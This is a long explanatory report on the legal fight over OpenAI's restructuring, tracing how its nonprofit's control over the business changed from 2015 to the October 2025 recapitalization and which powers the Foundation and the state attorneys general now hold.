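# The fight over OpenAI's restructuring and who controls AGI

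## How a charity came to control OpenAI, and the plan to end that control (2015 to December 2024)

OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT. Its stated mission is to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. By AGI it means AI that works largely on its own and does better than people at most work of economic value. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware charity, OpenAI, Inc. In 2019 the charity, usually called the nonprofit, set up a business under its control to raise money from investors. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control. Former employees, law professors and California nonprofits objected, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. In October 2025 OpenAI completed a different restructuring, under which the charity appoints the directors of the business.

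OpenAI's leaders have said that AGI could create far more value than any existing company, but that a misaligned system could do grievous harm to the world. Both possibilities make it important who can appoint, overrule or stop the people in charge.

### Why the founders chose a charity

In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in an email that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google owned DeepMind, which was then the leading AI company and the only major one openly trying to build AGI. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, while the staff would earn start-up-like rewards if it worked. The email became public in a lawsuit that Musk later brought. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the two attorneys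 general from opponents of the restructuring, quotes it as evidence that the founders feared AGI being controlled by a company that answers to shareholders. The email is also evidence that private reward was part of the plan before OpenAI existed.

OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs, and promised to "build value for everyone rather than shareholders" (OpenAI, 2015). Its backers pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI later said it had received $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk.

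The wording of the charity's purpose has changed. The original certificate of incorporation, as quoted from a court exhibit by the fact-checking site Lenz, gave the specific purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology. In the amended articles of April 2020, the purpose is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and not anyone's private gain. That purpose does not include the company's survival, its lead over rivals or building AGI. In its Charter, the 2018 statement of its principles for pursuing the mission, OpenAI committed to trying to build safe AGI itself, but also to considering the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. Brockman said more bluntly in 2019 that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

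OpenAI has sometimes described building AGI as its mission rather than as a means to it. In its tax filing for 2021, as Fortune (2026) reproduces it, the mission became to "build general-purpose artificial intelligence that benefits humanity". OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) likewise describes a mission "to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity". If the mission is to build AGI, whatever helps OpenAI raise money and stay ahead serves it almost by definition. But if the mission is for AGI to go well whoever builds it, a change that strengthens the company while weakening the charity's control needs a separate defence. The opponents have the stronger argument here, because a tax form cannot amend a corporate charter, and Delaware courts give a charter its plain meaning unless it is ambiguous.

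The Charter also contains OpenAI's most unusual promise, the stop-and-assist commitment. OpenAI worried that a late race to AGI could leave no time for safety precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements and names nobody to judge whether a rival qualifies, so the promise depends on the people who control OpenAI and the duties they are under. Altman (2026) did not repeat the promise in *Our principles*, as Euronews (2026) noted, although he did expect periods of collaboration with other AGI efforts.

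### Whom the directors answer to

A fiduciary duty is a director's legal duty to act with loyalty and care for a given beneficiary or purpose. In an ordinary company, directors owe this duty to the corporation and its shareholders, but a charity has no shareholders. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that those who control a charitable corporation have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". An act that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals is outside the corporation's powers, even if disinterested directors approve it.

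Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, can enforce the duty because OpenAI incorporated in Delaware, where state law makes the attorney general the representative of a charity's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also has authority because OpenAI holds its charitable assets in California, where state law gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts. Charities that hold assets or do business in California must register with his office, as OpenAI (2017) did. According to the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025), all the assets of such a charity are held in a charitable trust, and the attorney general must ensure that they serve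 its purpose. OpenAI's lawyers have never fully conceded how far California's authority extends, and their reply to the petition set the question aside while the company was cooperating with both offices.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* chapter, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the certificate of incorporation. But they owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and only if together they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit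 to $157B valued company* put the valuation at $157 billion, at which 2% of a privately held OpenAI would have cost about $3.1 billion.

Even when a shareholder has standing to sue, the legal test is lenient toward directors. They meet their duty to balance the company's interests if they are informed and disinterested and their decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". No Delaware court had ruled on PBC directors' duties when OpenAI published its plan in 2024. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes the first ruling, from July 2026. The board of a private PBC had approved a financing that would raise two investors' stake from about 25% of the company to nearly 85%. Shareholders sued, and the court dismissed the case, in part because they had challenged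 the price rather than the board's balancing as a whole. The same latitude would protect a board that put safety ahead of profit, although PBC law only permits that choice, while charity law can require it.

### The capped-profit company of 2019

Donations did not keep pace with the cost of computing. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power to train as GPT-1, released two years earlier. OpenAI estimated in 2019 that it would need on the order of $10 billion to build AGI, but a charity cannot raise money by selling shares.

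OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could hold a stake. The nonprofit transferred certain assets to the company in exchange for a capped stake. OpenAI says an independent appraiser set the stake's value. Three years earlier, the nonprofit had told the tax authority that it intended to keep ownership of any intellectual property it developed, the Associated Press found.

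The nonprofit controlled the for-profit through a company it wholly owned, OpenAI GP LLC. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* explains that, after OpenAI added more layers underneath, a holding company pooled the interests of the nonprofit, the employees and the investors, and Microsoft held a minority economic interest. Every investor and employee signed papers accepting that the Charter came first, even if that meant losing some or all of their stake. The operating agreement, quoted in Frazier (2025), *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, put the duty to the mission and the Charter's principles above "any obligation to generate a profit".

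The profit cap limited what an investor could take out. For the first round, the limit was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor. Altman said in 2021 that they were down to single-digit multiples, according to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. If AGI proved as lucrative as OpenAI expected, most of the money would go to the nonprofit.

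To keep the nonprofit's board from favoring investors, OpenAI allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake, and barred those directors from voting on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. In March 2019, the board had three employees (Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever) and five outsiders, including Reid Hoffman, whose charitable foundation had invested in the new company.

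OpenAI planned to withhold AGI itself from its investors. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI agreed to license it only "pre-AGI technologies". The nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had attained AGI, according to OpenAI's website, as quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*. In principle, the charity could therefore cut off its largest investor by determining that AGI had been attained. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) relays a December 2024 report that the two companies agreed on a far more commercial test in 2023. Under that test, AGI would count as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This measures earning potential and has little to do with the Charter's definition of AGI. On the reported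 terms, if the board had judged a dangerous system to be AGI before it could earn that much, it would have had no contractual ground for withholding the system from Microsoft.

In May 2023, Altman described OpenAI's structure under oath to a US Senate subcommittee. He said that the nonprofit was the principal entity and fully controlled the for-profit. The nonprofit's directors had to act for the mission, and its principal beneficiary was "humanity, not OpenAI investors". Most of the board's members were independent, and those members held no equity. Binding commitments capped profits. Microsoft had no board seat, and AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Altman said this structure ensures that OpenAI "remains focused on" its long-term mission.

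### The board uses its power

Six months later, in November 2023, the board removed Altman as chief executive and director, and Brockman as a director. Its stated reason was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with its members, as Olson (2026) recalls in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*. The board needed nobody's approval, and investors had no vote on the decision.

Altman's removal lasted only days. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees backed him, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft along with colleagues. If the board had not given way, it would have kept its legal authority over a company without staff. Altman returned as chief executive and later as a director, and Brockman returned as president. Critics attribute the revolt to the employees' financial stakes. OpenAI's lawyers call that baseless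 and credit devotion to the mission. Whatever the motive, the board could not in practice enforce its legal power to dismiss the chief executive.

In the following months OpenAI added five independent directors, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up a whistleblower hotline. Microsoft took a nonvoting observer's seat on the board and gave it up in July 2024. The charity's formal powers over the business did not change.

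### The plan of 27 December 2024

According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, news broke in September 2024 that Altman planned to remove the nonprofit board's control and take equity worth billions. Altman confirmed that OpenAI was considering changing its structure but denied a rumour that he would receive a 7% stake. Jennings opened Delaware's review on 9 October, eleven weeks before OpenAI published its plan.

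OpenAI (2024) published a restructuring plan on 27 December. The for-profit would become a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), with ordinary shares and OpenAI's mission as its public benefit, and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its existing interest for shares in the PBC, at a value determined by independent advisers, and would hire its own staff to pursue charitable work in "health care, education, and science". OpenAI predicted that the nonprofit would become one of the best-resourced in history.

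OpenAI's main reason for the plan was to raise money. Rivals were investing hundreds of billions of dollars, and OpenAI wrote that investors at that scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The company later disclosed in a court filing that investors in its latest rounds had already insisted on terms that would release them from some funding commitments, or let them withdraw their money with interest, if it failed to simplify its capital structure. Its lawyers told Bonta that many others had declined to invest at all.

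This explains why OpenAI wanted ordinary shares and an end to the caps, but not why the charity had to give up control. A nonprofit can control a company that issues ordinary shares, as OpenAI itself accepted in May 2025. Only one of the stated reasons concerned control. OpenAI wrote that the existing structure did not allow directors to give direct weight to the interests of the people "who would finance the mission". That restriction was the structure's purpose. When asked in 2019 why OpenAI had not simply become a PBC, Brockman had said it needed custom rules, including a fiduciary duty to the Charter, capped returns and full control for the nonprofit.

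OpenAI did not say what would happen to the caps, the reservation of AGI or the stop-and-assist commitment. Fortune (2024) expected the limits on investors' returns and the AGI exception to change. The nonprofit could no longer have given orders, but it would have kept some leverage as a large shareholder. It would probably have held enough shares to meet the 2% threshold for a lawsuit, though the suit would have been judged under the forgiving PBC test. The attorneys general could still have policed how the charity managed its shares and spent its money. But the PBC's board would have decided whether to release a model, and its directors owe the public no duty that an attorney general could enforce.

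OpenAI therefore had to complete the transaction without being blocked by the two state officials while they still had that power. Frazier doubts that state attorneys general have the resources or the political will for such a task. Jennings hired independent counsel and an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to examine the deal. Her office also filed a brief disclosing its investigation to the federal court in California hearing Musk's suit against OpenAI. Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reported the brief on 2 January.

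## The campaign against the plan and OpenAI's reversal (2025)

OpenAI's critics agreed that the December plan was unlawful or at least unwise, but disagreed about the remedy. Some wanted the nonprofit to keep control of the business. Others thought the nonprofit's board had already failed and wanted to remove the charity's assets from the board's control.

### What the objectors asked for

Encode, a youth-led group that had co-sponsored an AI safety bill in California, objected first. On the day OpenAI published its plan, Encode asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit supporting his request for an order to halt the restructuring. In Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024), its lawyers asked how a company obliged to seek returns for investors could lawfully stop competing with a rival and start helping it. They also pointed to an emergency power that Altman had described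 in an October 2022 text message, which OpenAI itself had published. He wrote that the capped-profit structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". A charity that merely held shares in a PBC could not do that. The court accepted the brief, according to *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, but denied Musk the order. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that the judge called it "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed.

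Twelve former OpenAI employees had less success with the same court. On 11 April 2025 the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked it to accept their brief, in which they wrote that giving up the nonprofit's controlling role "would fundamentally violate its mission", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025). One of them, Todor Markov, declared that the Charter had served as a "smoke screen" to attract idealistic staff. Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, but much of his savings was still in OpenAI equity, and he told Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, that he stood to lose money if Musk won. *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied* quotes the order in which the judge refused the brief because it contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues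 then before her. She did not rule on whether the employees' account was true.

The San Francisco Foundation and more than 50 other organizations, including several labor groups, went further in their *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) of 9 April, which urged California Attorney General Bonta to sue OpenAI and halt the restructuring. They wanted the charity's assets, including its right to control the business, valued at no less than the $97.4 billion that Musk and other investors had bid for them, and then transferred to charities fully independent of OpenAI. In the 1990s, California regulators had similarly required nonprofit health providers that became for-profit companies to fund independent foundations.

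The petitioners saw no point in leaving the assets with a board that had tried to dismiss Altman in 2023 and failed. They also objected that OpenAI had dropped its commitment to open-source technology from the charity's stated purpose shortly after partnering with Microsoft. They doubted that the charity would receive much money under the existing profit caps. According to press reports they cited, Microsoft would take up to 75% of profits until it had recovered its investment, then 49% until it reached a cap of $92 billion. The nonprofit would receive 2% in that second phase.

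OpenAI's lawyers answered the petition on 15 May. They argued that the health-care cases relied on a statute that applies only to health facilities, that the charity had received fair value for what it transferred in 2019, and that Musk's bid was a sham. The point about the statute is fair, but the petitioners also relied on the general law of charitable trusts, which covers any charity. The lawyers also denied that OpenAI proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control. OpenAI had dropped that proposal by then, but it was the published plan when the petitioners wrote, as the newsletter Obsolete noted in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*.

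The petitioners' remedy had its own weakness, because an independent charity that received only money or shares would be free of OpenAI's management but would have no say over AGI. It would be a stronger check than the existing board only if it also received the power to appoint and dismiss the people running the business. The petitioners seemed to accept that somebody else might buy control, since they asked for a price that included it.

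### The open letter

Not for Private Gain opposed selling control at any price. Its letter to Bonta and Jennings is dated 17 April, and the group published it on 23 April and sent a copy to the nonprofit's board, Fortune reported. Ten former OpenAI employees signed it, as did the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Margaret Mitchell, the Nobel-winning economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and law professors including Lessig, Lucian Bebchuk and Katharina Pistor.

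The signatories began with the charity's specific purpose. California's courts require a charity to use contributions for the purpose they were given for, even if another use would also benefit the public. A nonprofit that funded work in health care, education and science, as OpenAI proposed, might do a great deal of good without helping to make AGI safe or share its benefits.

They then compared the structure of the time with the December plan, using six safeguards that OpenAI's leaders had themselves described as important.

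| Safeguard | Existing structure | December 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | Yes | No |
| Leaders have a fiduciary duty to the charitable purpose, which the attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No |
| Investors' profits are capped, and the nonprofit owns the rest | Yes | Rumored no |
| OpenAI commits to a majority-independent board | Yes | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit, for the benefit of humanity | Yes | No by default |
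| The stop-and-assist commitment applies | Yes | Unknown |

Only the losses in the top two rows follow directly from handing control to a PBC. The other entries reflect rumors, default rules and OpenAI's silence, and OpenAI could have restored some of those safeguards by contract. The signatories replied that such a promise would be weak, because a PBC could later abandon the stop-and-assist commitment without any reason connected to the mission.

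They next argued that no price could compensate the charity for losing control. They asked the attorneys general to imagine a nonprofit for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project to a for-profit company in 1943 so that the nonprofit could pursue other good causes. They added that OpenAI was not even offering to pay for control, since the shares would only replace the nonprofit's existing economic interest.

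OpenAI's lawyers replied that the nonprofit would gain quicker access to capital and to the PBC's technology and staff. This does not answer the objection, since a charity may gain wealth from a company without having any power over it. The comparison with 1943 is imperfect, though, because the United States had one atomic bomb project, whereas OpenAI was one of several companies trying to build AGI. Controlling OpenAI would therefore not determine how AGI turned out. But whoever controls a leading developer can delay or stop its models, and the nonprofit could hardly use its new wealth to buy that power elsewhere.

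### Does a restrained developer have to stay ahead?

OpenAI's main defense was that it had to compete. Its lawyers pointed out that Google was committed to spending $75 billion on AI, that Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion that year, and that Musk's company xAI had raised more than $12 billion. They warned that if OpenAI could not keep up, AGI might end up with a few companies that had no charitable mission. They also said that many investors had declined to take part in recent rounds. Obsolete contrasted this with an earlier Bloomberg report that the October 2024 round was oversubscribed, but both can be true, because a round can attract more money than it needs even after many investors have refused.

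Not for Private Gain had argued in April that competitive advantage is not a charitable purpose. It said OpenAI's structure put it at a competitive disadvantage by design, and that beating rivals would serve the mission only if humanity were better off with OpenAI reaching AGI first. The signatories doubted that, citing reports of rushed safety tests, a broken promise to give 20% of its computing power to the team responsible for AGI safety, and non-disparagement agreements forced on departing staff. They added that if the worry was that a Chinese company would win, OpenAI could lend its computing power and talent to another American developer.

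OpenAI's argument has some merit. A cautious developer that falls far behind has little influence over how others build AGI, and little to offer a project it might want to assist. The Charter says OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective. If less careful companies overtook OpenAI because it lacked money, the mission could suffer.

But the argument holds only if OpenAI would remain more restrained than its competitors. Its legal duty to put humanity first was the clearest difference between them, and the December plan would have removed that duty from the people running the business. xAI and Anthropic were already PBCs. If OpenAI gave up charitable control to stay ahead, it might succeed without being any safer than the companies it beat.

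OpenAI also questioned its critics' motives. Its lawyers mentioned Musk nearly twenty times in a thirteen-page letter, by Obsolete's count, and wrote that many of the company's most powerful detractors "stand to massively profit if OpenAI falters". Musk did have such an interest, since he owned a competitor. In April 2026 OpenAI asked both attorneys general to investigate his efforts to block the restructuring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). But Orson Aguilar, a leader of the California coalition, objected to the implication that its members were working with Musk. Not for Private Gain said that no OpenAI competitor funded it or employed any of its signatories. Musk's interest is a reason to check his claims carefully, but it doesn't affect what Delaware law requires of a charity.

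The signatories' remaining objection was that no public official would be able to enforce the duty to the public. Enforcement would pass to shareholders, most of whom would gain financially if the company gave more weight to profit. OpenAI's lawyers did not answer this directly, because the company had changed its plan by the time they replied.

### The reversal of 5 May

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The rest of the plan stayed mostly the same. The business would still become a PBC with the same mission, everyone would hold ordinary stock, and the nonprofit would be a large shareholder. OpenAI would also remove the profit caps, which Altman wrote had made sense when one AGI effort seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

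That is a weak reason for abolishing the caps. If competition made enormous profits unlikely, the caps would cost investors little, and OpenAI could have left the original ones in place. Some later investors had much lower caps, which OpenAI might reach without enormous profits, so removing the caps was valuable to them. The nonprofit gave up its claim to everything above the caps. That claim would have been worth most if AGI arrived, which is what OpenAI was founded to prepare for.

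Bret Taylor, who chaired the nonprofit's board, said it had decided to keep control after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the offices of both attorneys general. Neither official had gone to court to stop the plan, and neither needed to, because they could still block the restructuring OpenAI had promised investors. SoftBank, the Japanese investor, could withdraw $10 billion of a $30 billion commitment if the restructuring failed, according to Obsolete. The influence of the open letter and the petition is less clear. OpenAI did not name the civic leaders, but it dropped the part of the plan that both groups had attacked most strongly.

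Investors took the news calmly. Altman said SoftBank had reaffirmed its commitment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025). PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge* reported that he called the compromise good enough for investors to be "happy to continue to fund us", and that Taylor described the new arrangement as "extremely close" to the old one. SoftBank's finance chief said on an earnings call that, from the company's perspective, "nothing has really changed". This badly weakens the December case for ending the nonprofit's control, since investors were willing to fund OpenAI with that control in place. They may have accepted it because they did not expect it to constrain them much.

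OpenAI's lawyers gave Bonta more detail ten days later. The nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time, for any reason. The PBC would also need the nonprofit's consent to change the mission or sell the company. At first, the two boards would probably have the same members, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI Reverses Course, Says Its Nonprofit Will Continue to Control Business*.

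### How little "control" could mean

Five critics, four of whom had signed the open letter, sent the attorneys general a follow-up in May, before OpenAI's letter to Bonta became public. They were Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee; Tyler Whitmer and Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology; Nathan Calvin of Encode; and Michael Dorff, a law professor at UCLA. OpenAI had published few details, so they examined what control would mean under Delaware's default rules. Not for Private Gain called the reversal a possible "step in the right direction", but found all six safeguards still missing or in doubt. The only certain change was for the worse, since OpenAI had now confirmed that it would end the profit caps.

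Their reasoning depends on the difference between managing a company and owning votes in it. Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit managed the business. In a PBC, the company's own board runs the business. A controlling shareholder can choose that board but cannot order its members to follow a charity's duties instead of their own. The Delaware Supreme Court has described shareholders' control as "often latent and indirect in form".

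If the PBC's directors released a profitable model that the nonprofit considered dangerous, the nonprofit could replace them. But the new directors would have the same legal duty to balance profit against the mission, and might feel bound to make the same choice. The attorneys general could do no more than the nonprofit, because they supervise its board, not the PBC's.

This part of the argument goes somewhat too far. PBC directors have wide discretion, so the nonprofit could appoint people who would put safety first. An attorney general could also act against nonprofit directors who did nothing while the PBC defeated the mission. But a PBC director who put profit first would have the same discretion. Whether the mission prevailed would depend on whom the nonprofit appointed and how closely it watched them. Under the revised plan, it would at first be appointing and watching its own board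 members.

The five proposed adding the missing duty to the PBC's certificate of incorporation, so that its directors and officers would owe their primary duty to the mission and the Charter. To enforce this, they asked that either the nonprofit receive powers at least as strong as those it already had, including the power to fire executives, or an independent body oversee the PBC as robustly as the attorneys general oversaw the existing company. In its letter to Bonta, OpenAI granted the nonprofit the power to remove directors but did not mention executives, and it described the PBC's duty as a balance of three interests. Whitmer told Obsolete that the new powers were "a far cry from the direct control" that the nonprofit still had.

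### The subpoenas

While the attorneys general were still reviewing the revised plan, OpenAI began demanding documents from its critics. In early August it served separate subpoenas on Encode and on Calvin personally, according to Krietzberg's *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (2025). NBC News found in *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) that at least seven nonprofits that had criticized the company had received subpoenas by October. OpenAI issued them all as part of its litigation with Musk.

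Calvin went public in October, after California's governor signed SB 53, an AI transparency law that Encode had helped draft. His post, reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, described a sheriff's deputy coming to his door with a subpoena as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI wanted any communications between Encode, Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Calvin said there were none. It also asked for all of Encode's documents and communications about SB 53 or its "potential impact on OpenAI", according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group The Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked him to list every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public with whom the group had discussed the restructuring.

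Calvin accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics and to imply that Musk was behind them all. He said Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied the accusation and called the subpoenas a routine part of the case. He argued that Encode had backed Musk's attempt to block the restructuring and that deputies often work as process servers, according to *OpenAI allegedly sent police to an AI regulation advocate's door*.

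Kwon's explanation covers some of the requests, since a party to a lawsuit may reasonably ask who is paying for a brief supporting its opponent. Encode had already told the court, however, that only it and its lawyers had funded the brief. Kwon's explanation also doesn't cover why OpenAI needed Encode's papers on a state bill, or the names of the journalists Johnston had spoken to. Whatever OpenAI intended, answering such requests is expensive for a small group. Encode had three full-time employees, according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025), and Calvin said that free legal help had saved it thousands of dollars, perhaps tens of thousands.

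## The October 2025 settlement and the powers it gave to each party

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, in the form it had outlined in May. The nonprofit, the employees and the investors exchanged their interests in the capped-profit company for ordinary shares in a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, in what OpenAI called a recapitalization. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announced that the foundation "remains in control of the for-profit".

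The extent of that control depends on terms that the two attorneys general negotiated. On 27 October, Bonta and the nonprofit signed a memorandum in which he agreed not to object to the restructuring, provided that what OpenAI had told him was accurate (California Attorney General, 2025). Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day, with nearly identical conditions. In September, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides, both officials had written to OpenAI's board that its charitable mission required safe deployment and that they would enforce it, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*.

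Some of the terms are in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document. Others are in contracts between the Foundation and the PBC, or in promises to the two officials.

### Choosing and removing directors

The Foundation's main power comes from Class N stock, which only it holds. As long as it keeps these shares, its board alone appoints the PBC's directors. It can also replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Other shareholders have a limited power of removal too, although Obsolete and Transformer described the Foundation's as exclusive. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that, under the certificate, a two-thirds vote of the shareholders can also remove directors, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

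Such a vote would be hard to win. Suppose that every ordinary share carries one vote and that the Foundation votes its 26% against removal. The other shareholders hold 74%, so about 90% of their shares would have to support the motion to reach the required 66.7%. Microsoft holds about 27% and could defeat the motion by siding with the Foundation, since employees and other investors have only 47%. These are ownership figures, and voting shares may differ a little. Even if the motion passed, the other shareholders could remove only two members of the eight-person board that the PBC had at closing, and the Foundation would choose the replacements.

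The protection weakens if the PBC sells new shares and the Foundation's stake shrinks. If the stake fell to 20%, the other shareholders would need about 83% of their own votes to remove a director, and at 10% they would need about 74%. They still could not choose a director, but they could threaten to remove any who seemed too willing to sacrifice profit.

Neither official got the Foundation the power to dismiss the PBC's chief executive. In 2023, a majority of the nonprofit's board could remove Altman. Bylaws adopted in October 2025 now require a vote of two thirds of the PBC's non-employee directors, according to David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and expert witness for Musk. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) summarizes his analysis. The board had seven such directors at closing, so three of them could have kept Altman in office. The Foundation could first replace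 those directors with people willing to dismiss him, but most of the people voting on the replacements would be voting on their own colleagues or themselves.

### The Class N vetoes

Class N stock also lets the Foundation block certain changes. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission or the corporate governance guidelines, sell the company or its material assets, or issue more Class N stock. It also needs approval to create new shares that can vote in director elections, except for some Class B shares, and to amend the certificate or bylaws in any way that would "disproportionately and adversely" affect the Foundation's Class N rights.

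These vetoes protect the structure but do not let the Foundation run the business. They do not cover the PBC's budget, lobbying, contracts or choice of chief executive, and they do not stop the PBC from diluting the Foundation's stake by selling ordinary shares.

The Foundation's board may also give up its Class N stock, which the memorandum does not forbid. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, asked what would happen if Altman wanted the board to do so. But the Foundation must notify Bonta before it consents to a change of control, and giving up the stock would probably count as one. Its directors would also have to show that giving away the charity's main power served its purpose.

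### Safety and security decisions

The PBC's directors balance profit against the mission in most matters, as in any PBC. On safety and security issues, however, the certificate requires them to consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". OpenAI's critics had requested something close to this in May, but they wanted the mission to come first in every decision.

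The rule's scope depends on what counts as a safety and security issue. Cutting short a model's safety tests clearly counts, but lobbying against a safety law may not. Not for Private Gain (2026) calls it regrettable that the rule does not expressly cover such lobbying. It also reports that, as of September 2026, OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security issue".

The rule also allows a director to argue, as OpenAI did in defending the restructuring, that a delay would let a less careful company reach AGI first. The director may not favor a quick release because it would make money. thezvi took the rule to exclude competitive pressure and market timing, which reads too much into it. An outsider would struggle to tell whether a director making that argument believed it or just found it convenient.

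The Foundation exercises its most direct power over the technology through its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The SSC can require safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The memorandum also promises the SSC an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions relating to safety and security. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board, but he can attend all its meetings and must receive the information its directors regularly receive.

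This is a stronger check than the power to replace directors, because the committee can stop a particular model without persuading the PBC's board. But the only halt the memorandum mentions is a halt to a release. The committee also oversees model development, and its approval right may cover training and internal use, but OpenAI has not published the contract that would settle this. The gap matters for AGI because a dangerous system could do harm before its release, and a company could gain a great deal of power by using one privately.

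The committee's independence is also limited. Only its chair has to stay off the PBC's board. The other three members at closing, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, were also PBC directors. They must consider only the mission when they act for the committee, but they weigh profit as well when they act as PBC directors.

### What the attorneys general can do

Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior PBC executives must be available to meet it every quarter. The Foundation must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a material reduction in its Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. He can hire experts to review the proposal, and the Foundation pays their reasonable costs. Jennings secured similar terms,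 but they don't require notice of a headquarters move.

The notice gives each official time to ask a court to stop a transaction, but it does not give either one a veto. Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and Bonta kept all his other legal rights.

Both officials still supervise only the charity, though they could sue SSC members who approved a dangerous model for commercial reasons. The Foundation is also the only OpenAI party to the memorandum, but a lawyer from the operating business signed on the Foundation's behalf. If the PBC broke one of its terms, Bonta's clearest claim would be against the Foundation, which would then have to make the PBC comply.

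Not for Private Gain suggested that this narrower oversight might be more active in practice, because the officials now have regular meetings and specific terms to enforce. That is plausible, since under the old structure they could investigate the whole enterprise through the nonprofit but were not required to review it every few months.

### Which terms are hardest to change

The certificate contains the mission, the mission-only rule, the Class N vetoes and the limits on removing directors. The PBC cannot change its mission or weaken the Class N rights without the Foundation's consent. The Foundation also holds enough shares to sue if the PBC's directors ignore their balancing duty.

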